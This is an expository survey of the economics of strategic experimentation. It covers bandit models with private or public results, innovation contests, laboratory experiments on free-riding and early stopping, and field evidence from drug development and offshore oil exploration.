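The condition on beliefs rules out a strange kind of threat. Renault and colleagues require that anyone who sees a player choose the safe arm infers that all of that player's trials have failed, because a player who has succeeded would never choose it. If the player goes back to work on the next turn, others must not take this as a sign of success. Without the condition, Ben could respond to Ann's unexpected rest by deciding that she had succeeded and working for ever. She would then learn nothing more about his results from his actions,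 and to avoid this she might keep experimenting for too long. In the December 2025 version, they construct Nash equilibria of this kind with about 2.3 times the optimal number of trials.

The model also needs turns of a fixed length, because in continuous time a player could send a coded message about her results by briefly switching arms, with almost no loss of payoff.

The comparison with public results is the firmest of these findings because it covers all Nash equilibria. The limits of N∗∗ − 2 and 2N∗∗ cover only pure equilibria, which do not always exist. If players are very patient and λ is not close to 1, there is no pure equilibrium with reasonable beliefs for priors near the one-person stopping belief. This happens in the running example if each second counts as one trial. In such cases, the players have to randomise, and they sometimes stop at beliefs above p̂.

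### When players can talk

Heidhues and colleagues study nearly the same game, but let the players send each other free messages before each choice. The players have no reason to lie. A player who has succeeded knows that the project is good and does not care what the other believes. Falsely claiming a success would make the other player work for ever, so the liar could learn nothing more from him.

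Any equilibrium with public results is therefore also possible with private results and honest messages. But the players can do better by agreeing to report only at the end. They both work for as long as the joint optimum requires, then say whether they have succeeded. The delay does no harm, because both would have been working during that time anyway.

Hiding results also reduces the temptation to free-ride, since each player sees only half of the failures. In the running example, 81 seconds of work are jointly optimal from a prior of 0.5. After that much work, a player who knows only her own failures still believes the project is good with probability 0.31, compared with 0.164 if the two share their results.

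If the prior is high enough, at least 0.69 in the example, her belief stays above the myopic level until the reports are due. The project's expected payoff then exceeds the safe arm's throughout, so she has no reason to rest. For lower priors, Heidhues and colleagues rely on a threat that Renault and colleagues rule out, in which one player becomes certain that the project is good if the other rests too early. With that threat and short enough periods, the players can reach the joint optimum from any prior.

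### When leaving is final

Players can be less willing to continue when results are private. *On Games of Strategic Experimentation* (Rosenberg, Salomon and Vieille, 2010) studies two players who can never return to a project after leaving it. If one player's project being good makes the other's more likely to be good, they continue below the one-person stopping belief when results are public, but stop exactly at that belief when results are private.

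An uncertain player stays for another moment only if something might happen that would make her glad she stayed. That could be her partner's success if results are public. But if results are private, all she can see is her partner leaving, which is bad news and makes her want to leave too.

Making exit final also removes free-riding, because a player who leaves cannot return to use what the others discover. As Heidhues and colleagues point out, each player who stays then pays for one experiment and learns from two, which is the same trade-off the group faces. With public results, two players in the running example could therefore continue to 0.164.

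### When effort is hidden

*Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) studies the reverse case, in which all team members would see their joint project succeed but can't see how hard the others are working. Effort declines over time but never stops completely, and larger teams take longer to succeed.

Team members need not do better by watching each other more closely. If the others see one member rest, they know that the project has had less work than planned, so they stay more optimistic and may do more of the work later, which makes resting attractive. If they cannot see her rest, they assume that she worked without success and become more pessimistic. Bonatti and Hörner find that a deadline helps, because it limits how long people can put off work.

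If successes are private as well, a deadline can give people a reason to hide them. In *Delay and Deadlines* (Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn, 2014), partners contribute to a common project and each knows only whether their own part has succeeded. When the deadline is near, those who have succeeded keep quiet so that the others go on trying. Players in the game of Heidhues and colleagues have no such motive, since a player who has succeeded gains nothing from anyone else's work.

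### Competing for one prize

The players so far have not been rivals, but in *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2015) they compete for a prize. One of the paper's examples is Netflix, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its recommendations when nobody knew whether this was possible. The organiser needs only one success and sees who has succeeded. Each contestant works in secret at a cost of c per unit of time and sees only their own result, unless the organiser announces more. There is no discounting.

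The obvious way to run a contest is to give the whole prize w to the first person who succeeds and announce the success immediately. Everyone then works until their shared belief falls to c/(λw), the stopping belief for a project that ends with one success. Adding contestants speeds up the search but does not change the total work or the chance of success.

Halac and colleagues show that keeping successes secret and sharing the prize can together make people search for longer. If the organiser keeps successes secret but still gives the whole prize to the first winner, people give up earlier, because somebody may already have won. Sharing the prize while announcing successes doesn't help either, because it lowers the reward for succeeding first.

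Take two contestants, an even prior, a λ of 1/100 per second, a cost of 1 per second and a prize of 500. Everyone who succeeds before the end gets an equal share, and nobody learns the results until then. If both work until time T, a contestant who succeeds gets the whole prize if the rival fails and half of it otherwise. With an even prior, the two give up when

λwe^(−λT)/2 = c.

| Contest | Each gives up after | Chance of a success if one is possible |
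|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, successes announced | 69 seconds | 75% |
| Winner takes all, successes secret | 58 seconds | 69% |
| Equal shares, successes secret | 92 seconds | 84% |

Suppose a contestant in the last of these contests has failed for 69 seconds. If the rival has failed too, the project is just barely worth another second. If the rival has succeeded, the project is certainly possible and half the prize is still available, so another second of work would earn an expected 2.5 for a cost of 1. Going on is worthwhile in both cases, so it is worthwhile even though the contestant does not know which is true.

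For two contestants, Halac and colleagues find that the secret contest is better than the public one exactly when λw/2 is greater than c, so that half the prize is still enough to motivate them. With N contestants, complete secrecy is best if λw/N is greater than c. If there are too many contestants for that, the organiser should announce the successes only once n contestants have succeeded, where n is the largest number for which λw/n is at least c. In the example, n is five.

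Adding contestants can now raise the chance of success, even though all are equally able. In the example, the chance rises to 87% with three contestants but stays at 75% in the public winner-takes-all contest. This advantage depends on contestants learning from each other. In an earlier draft, Halac and colleagues note that the public winner-takes-all contest would always be best if everyone knew that success was possible, or if one contestant's results revealed nothing about another's chances.

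Hiding results and sharing the prize equally makes success more likely, but contestants may waste effort by working on after a rival has already found the answer. If the prize is as large as the value of the innovation, a public winner-takes-all contest already leads to the efficient amount of work, and any further search is wasteful. Secrecy with equal shares is more useful when the innovation is worth much more than the organiser can pay, because contestants in a public contest would then give up too early.

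## What people do in laboratory tests

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the prior, the payoffs, the arrival rate and the discount rate, and tells the participants what they are. The theory then gives an exact stopping time to compare with when people give up. In the few tests of the exponential bandit, people respond to the factors that matter in the theory, though often too weakly, and a person working alone usually stops too soon. When people share results, they leave some of the experimenting to each other and take turns.

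### One person and one uncertain project

Hudja and Woods ran the direct test of the one-person model. They varied the prior, the safe payoff and the discount factor (the weight on later payoffs, so a high factor means patience). Participants could switch arms in almost continuous time, so the researchers could measure fairly precisely how long each person was willing to go on without a success.

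As predicted, people persisted longer when the prior was higher, the safe payoff was lower or the discount factor was higher. But they responded too weakly to the prior and the safe payoff, and they typically gave up earlier than predicted.

In the running example, raising the prior from 0.5 to 0.75 should add 110 seconds to the search, and halving the safe payoff should add 98. Someone who spends about a minute on every project, with small adjustments, would add less than half of that time in either case. They would stop much too early on a promising project and perhaps too late on a poor one. How early people stop on average therefore depends partly on which projects the experimenter offers them.

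A 1997 experiment by Banks, Olson and Porter found no response to the discount rate or to the value of information. In their survey, Hudja and Woods advise caution about this result because the design made it hard to tell how long people were willing to explore.

### Why people might stop early

Several mistakes or preferences would make a person stop early. The stopping times below come from applying the theory to the running example and changing one thing at a time.

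| Person | Stops after |
|---|---|
| Follows the theory | 119 seconds |
| Values a good project's irregular income like a steady 20 points per second, not 25 | 79 seconds |
| Expects the game to last one minute on average, not two | 88 seconds |
| Counts only half of the lasting gain from a breakthrough | 88 seconds |
| Lowers the log-odds twice as fast as Bayes' rule | 60 seconds |
| Lowers the log-odds half as fast as Bayes' rule | 239 seconds |
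| Ignores the value of information | 41 seconds |

Someone who values irregular income less is risk-averse. Someone who expects the game to end soon misjudges the random ending that experimenters use in place of discounting. Two of the mistakes lead to the same stopping time, so experimenters cannot distinguish them with a single set of parameters.

Hudja and Woods changed their explanation of why people stop early. According to the abstract of their 2020 working paper, given in Woods's *List of Experimental Economics Papers*, they fitted a model that allowed for risk aversion, errors in weighing the prior against new evidence, and distorted probabilities. All three seemed to play a part, and risk aversion appeared to explain the early stopping. In their 2024 article, they conclude that neither risk aversion nor the random ending is the cause, and that the results are consistent with incorrect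 beliefs about exploration.

The later conclusion seems more likely. A fitted model can explain early stopping only by the causes it includes, and one of the errors in the 2020 model, slow updating, would by itself make people stop late. Hoelzemann and Klein also measured their participants' attitudes to risk and found no effect on behaviour in the same kind of bandit.

"Incorrect beliefs about exploration" could still mean that people read too much into each failure, or that they underestimate what further work could bring. Hudja's *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation* provides some evidence against the first explanation. In that study, people decided, alone or by vote, when to abandon a reform of uncertain value. They too stopped earlier than predicted, and additional treatments made wrong updating and risk aversion unlikely explanations. If early stopping has the same cause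 in both experiments, people probably misjudge the benefit of continuing more than the evidence against it.

Small stakes do not explain why people tend to stop too early. In the running example, a player who stops a minute too early loses an average of 58 points over the whole game, compared with 20 for stopping a minute too late. People who make careless mistakes but try to avoid the larger losses should therefore stop late more often than early.

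The survey by Hudja and Woods reports that people explore too much, rather than too little, when several arms are unknown, meaning that they choose arms with a lower expected payoff more often than the optimal plan would. In *Strategies in the Multi-Armed Bandit* (Hudja and Woods, 2025), participants repeatedly drew tickets from two or three boxes with unknown payout rates. The rules that best fitted most participants combined a comparison of the boxes with a bias towards the box they had chosen last.

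Part of this contrast may come from how researchers count random choices. When only one arm is unknown, a random switch to the safe arm counts as too little exploration. When several arms are unknown, a random switch to one with a worse record counts as too much. Random choice could therefore produce both findings, even if people valued information equally in both tasks.

### Pairs and threes who share results

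Hoelzemann and Klein tested the game with several players, using the payoffs and rates of the running example. Their 100 participants, at a university in Sydney, played in 20 pairs and 20 groups of three. Each group played six games, which ended at random after two minutes on average. Players could not divide their effort between the two arms, and they saw everyone's choices and payoffs on their screens.

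In half of the groups, all projects had the same quality, so players could learn about their own projects from each other's results. In the other half, the control, the projects' qualities were independent, so the others' results were uninformative. Hoelzemann and Klein drew the lengths of the games, the qualities and the times of the successes in advance and used the same draws in both conditions, so luck cannot explain the differences between the conditions.

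| | Pairs, same quality | Pairs, control | Threes, same quality | Threes, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average intensity | 0.594 | 0.818 | 0.539 | 0.839 |
| Intensity at high beliefs, where all should work | 0.675 | 0.899 | 0.632 | 0.932 |
| Intensity in the free-riding range | 0.505 | 0.776 | 0.510 | 0.779 |
| Switches per player and game | 3.07 | 0.79 | 2.26 | 0.78 |
| Time with exactly one person experimenting | 63% | 20% | 50% | 8% |
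| Cases in which a player used a cut-off | 29% | 83% | 33% | 79% |

Intensity is the share of time that players spend on the risky arm before a breakthrough or the end of the game. It was much lower when the projects had the same quality, but this alone does not prove that people were free-riding. When two players both work without success, their shared belief that the projects are good falls twice as fast as it would if only one worked, so they should stop sooner even if neither free-rides.

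This effect is large enough to account for the whole gap. If all players had worked until belief fell to 0.233 and then stopped, as in the best history-dependent equilibrium, average intensity in pairs with the experiment's draws would have been 0.609 when quality was the same and 0.820 in the control. These are almost exactly the observed figures. The turn-taking equilibria predict 0.604 for pairs with the same quality, so the overall average does not distinguish between these equilibria either.

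### The test for free-riding

A better test compares the two conditions at the same beliefs. Hoelzemann and Klein looked at the range from 0.233 to 0.343 for pairs, and up to 0.361 for threes. In this free-riding range, a person alone should work, and so should everybody in the best history-dependent equilibrium. In every Markov perfect equilibrium, at least one player rests. (Their table of thresholds gives joint-optimum stopping beliefs of 0.1031 for two players and 0.0535 for three, while the formula printed in the paper gives 0.164 and 0.127.)

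In this range, people whose projects shared a common quality worked about half the time, compared with 78% in the control. Faster learning cannot explain this difference, since the comparison holds belief constant. The difference is good evidence that people work less when they can learn from someone else's work.

The test relies on beliefs that Hoelzemann and Klein calculated with Bayes' rule, which may differ from what the players believed. In an experiment on innovation contests, Hudja found behaviour consistent with people giving more weight to their own failures than to their competitors'. Players who did this in the shared game would be more optimistic than the calculated beliefs, and so should work more. That would make free-riding harder to detect, but Hoelzemann and Klein still found the difference.

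It is less clear that people free-ride at the right beliefs. With a common quality, they also used the risky arm less than in the control at higher beliefs, where everybody should use it whatever the others do. If they were following a Markov equilibrium, intensity should fall more from the high beliefs to the free-riding range with a common quality than in the control. In pairs, it fell by 0.17 with a common quality and 0.12 in the control, a difference that Hoelzemann and Klein find statistically significant. In groups of three, it fell by 0.12 with a common quality and 0.15 in the control, and they find no significant difference.

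Some of the reduction in effort therefore comes from a general tendency to rest when others are producing useful information, even at beliefs where resting loses the player money. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that people may be trying to rest in the free-riding range but misjudging where it is.

### Working past the stopping belief

Many players kept using the risky arm at beliefs below 0.233, the point at which a player acting alone should stop. In the two games that lasted long enough to test this, pairs whose risky arms had a common quality still used them 51% of the time. Groups of three did so 33% of the time in the longest game. *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation* (Brütt, 2025) cites a 2020 experiment by Kwon in which groups also continued at lower beliefs than the theory predicts.

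Players in the control used the risky arm even more at these beliefs, between 66% and 76% of the time, so this was not the encouragement effect.

The control only appears to contradict the finding that people working alone stop too early. Belief in the control falls only while a player uses their own risky arm, so only those who had already persisted for two minutes could reach such a low belief, and the figure leaves out anyone who gave up earlier. Players in the control first switched to the safe arm after about 76 seconds on average, well before the predicted 119. That average understates their willingness to explore, because many games ended before the more patient players would have switched. Games last two minutes on average, and only 37% last at least 119 seconds.

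The control therefore contains both kinds of error, and they nearly cancel in the average intensity of 0.818, so the match between this average and the prediction does not show that individuals follow the theory.

### Which equilibrium the players resemble

In the best history-dependent equilibrium, players use the same cut-off as a person working alone. Participants in the control mostly used cut-offs, so the idea was not too difficult for them. But when the players' projects had the same quality, most participants abandoned cut-offs. They also switched three or four times as often as in the control and spent much more time with only one person experimenting.

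These patterns resemble the turn-taking equilibria of Keller and colleagues. Seeing only one player at work would be weak evidence by itself, because it would also happen if players simply gave up at different beliefs. But players who had given up would not return to work without a success, and these participants often did. In pairs, the first switch also came at a higher belief than in the control, after 36 seconds of combined work rather than 77, assuming both players had been working until then.

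Pairs fit the turn-taking pattern better than groups of three, perhaps because two people can coordinate their turns more easily. Pairs spent a significantly larger share of the time with one player working alone. They also switched more often and used fewer cut-offs, though these differences were not significant across all six games.

Hoelzemann and Klein do not regard this as conclusive evidence for Markov equilibrium. They suspect that taking turns appealed to people, even though the cut-off equilibrium is simpler and pays slightly more. If people take turns because it seems fair, their choice may depend on who worked last, which a Markov plan ignores. To an observer, this behavior can look the same as turn-taking in a Markov equilibrium.

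Payoffs do not settle the question. Players earned more when their projects had the same quality (1,236 points against 1,031 in pairs, and 1,420 against 981 in threes), so they did benefit from each other's results. But in pairs the best history-dependent equilibrium is worth only about ten points more than the turn-taking ones, or ten Australian cents at the experiment's exchange rate, while the standard deviation of a pair's average payoff was more than 1,200 points. Players therefore had little to gain from the better equilibrium and would have had great difficulty noticing that it was better.

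Hoelzemann and Klein recorded eye movements and found that players in pairs directed 39% of their looks at their partner's results when both projects had the same quality, compared with 14% in the control. Players also understood what a success meant. Across all the games, only six left the risky arm after a success that proved their project good.

### A test with only two decisions

The continuous-time game is complicated, and a mistake could have many causes. Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009), in *Be My Guinea Pig*, reduced the problem to two periods. In each period, a player either took a known safe payment or drew three balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, earning $5 for each red ball. Both players saw the results of any draws before the second period. The 52 participants played 20 rounds each, with a new urn and a new pairing every time.

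The safe payment was $4, $8 or $12, and each player knew the other's. If every mix is equally likely at the start, three draws are worth $7.50 on average, so a player with $4 should draw at once and a player with $12 should not. The interesting case is a player with $8, whose partner always has $4 or $12.

If the partner has $12 and will not draw, the $8 player gives up 50 cents by drawing in the first period but can use the results to choose better in the second, which is worth $1.25. Drawing is therefore better by 75 cents. If the partner has $4 and will draw, the $8 player sees three results free. Drawing three more would still cost 50 cents but add information worth only about 14 cents, so the $8 player does better not to draw.

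| Own safe payment | Partner's safe payment | Should draw first? | Did draw first |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $8 | yes | 95% |
| $8 | $4 | no | 22% |
| $8 | $12 | yes | 47% |
| $12 | $8 | no | 2% |

The $8 players drew about twice as often when nobody else would provide the information as when someone else would. People who ignored information would not have drawn in either case, and people who ignored their partner would have drawn equally often in both. Boyce and colleagues conclude that people behave strategically but undervalue information.

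In the experiment by Boyce and colleagues, the $8 players made the wrong choice 53% of the time when the mistake cost 75 cents, but only 22% of the time when it cost about 36 cents. Carelessness over small sums would have produced more mistakes when the loss was smaller. Undervaluing information would explain the results, but so would risk aversion, since the draws are a gamble and the safe payment is not. Participants also weren't told how likely each mix was. Hoelzemann and Klein point out that their choices may therefore reflect their own priors or a dislike of unknown odds.

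People do seem to value information. Hoelzemann and Klein describe earlier bandit experiments by Anderson in which participants explored too little but were willing to pay more for perfect information than the theory predicts. The participants may have valued the answer but disliked the uncertain process of finding it.

### When a success pays everyone

People free-rode less in another experiment, in which partners shared the reward as well as the information. Brütt had pairs choose how much effort to put into uncertain projects in two stages. A breakthrough by either partner paid both. Some pairs worked on one joint project and others on separate projects, and only some could see each other's effort.

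In the model of Bonatti and Hörner, partners on a joint project should work less if their effort is visible, because holding back keeps the other partner more optimistic. But in the experiment, teams largely overcame the free-riding problem. People worked more when their effort was visible, and they worked harder on joint projects than on separate ones.

Participants lowered their beliefs after failure, though by too little, and expected their partners to do the same, but they did not reduce their effort in response. Misunderstanding therefore does not explain the extra effort. Brütt attributes it to people setting an example and to norms of working hard, both of which become stronger when partners can see each other and work on the same thing.

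In Hoelzemann and Klein's game, by contrast, players kept their own lump sums and shared only the news. This may be why seeing each other's effort did not produce the same cooperation, although the experiments also differ in length and in the choices they offer. Free-riding may therefore be a greater danger among separate companies drilling near each other than within one company's research team.

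### Abandoned drugs and delayed oil wells

Outside the laboratory, the consequences are larger, but researchers cannot control the model's main quantities. *Trials and Terminations* (Krieger, 2021) studies how drug companies react when a competitor's project fails, comparing the change in decisions on affected projects with the change on others over the same period. A competitor's failure suggests that a similar drug may not work either, but it also leaves more of the market to a drug that does. According to *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), Krieger found that companies became more likely to suspend their own projects, so the bad news had a larger effect than the weaker competition.

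This supports the basic mechanism, in which one player's failure lowers another's belief. But we can't tell whether the companies stopped at the right time without knowing their priors, their costs and what success would have been worth to them.

Companies also abandon drugs for reasons other than falling belief. *Competition and Attrition in Drug Development* estimates that strategic withdrawals, in which a company leaves because of its competitors' projects, account for 8.4% of abandoned drugs on average and up to 35% for some diseases. Someone who assumed that companies abandon drugs only because they have lost confidence in them would therefore overestimate how pessimistic the companies had become.

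*Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* fits offshore exploration data with a model in which companies choose between drilling now and waiting to learn from their competitors' wells. In the fitted model, removing the incentive to free-ride would raise the industry's surplus by 52%, and a perfect flow of information between companies would raise it by 24%.

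These large gains suggest that waiting for others' results matters outside the laboratory, but they come from simulations of hypothetical industries and depend on the model being right about why companies wait. Drilling records show when a company acted but not what it believed. A company may leave a site alone for years because it expects little oil or because it expects its neighbour to drill first. If it gives up the site for good, we may never learn whether there was oil there.
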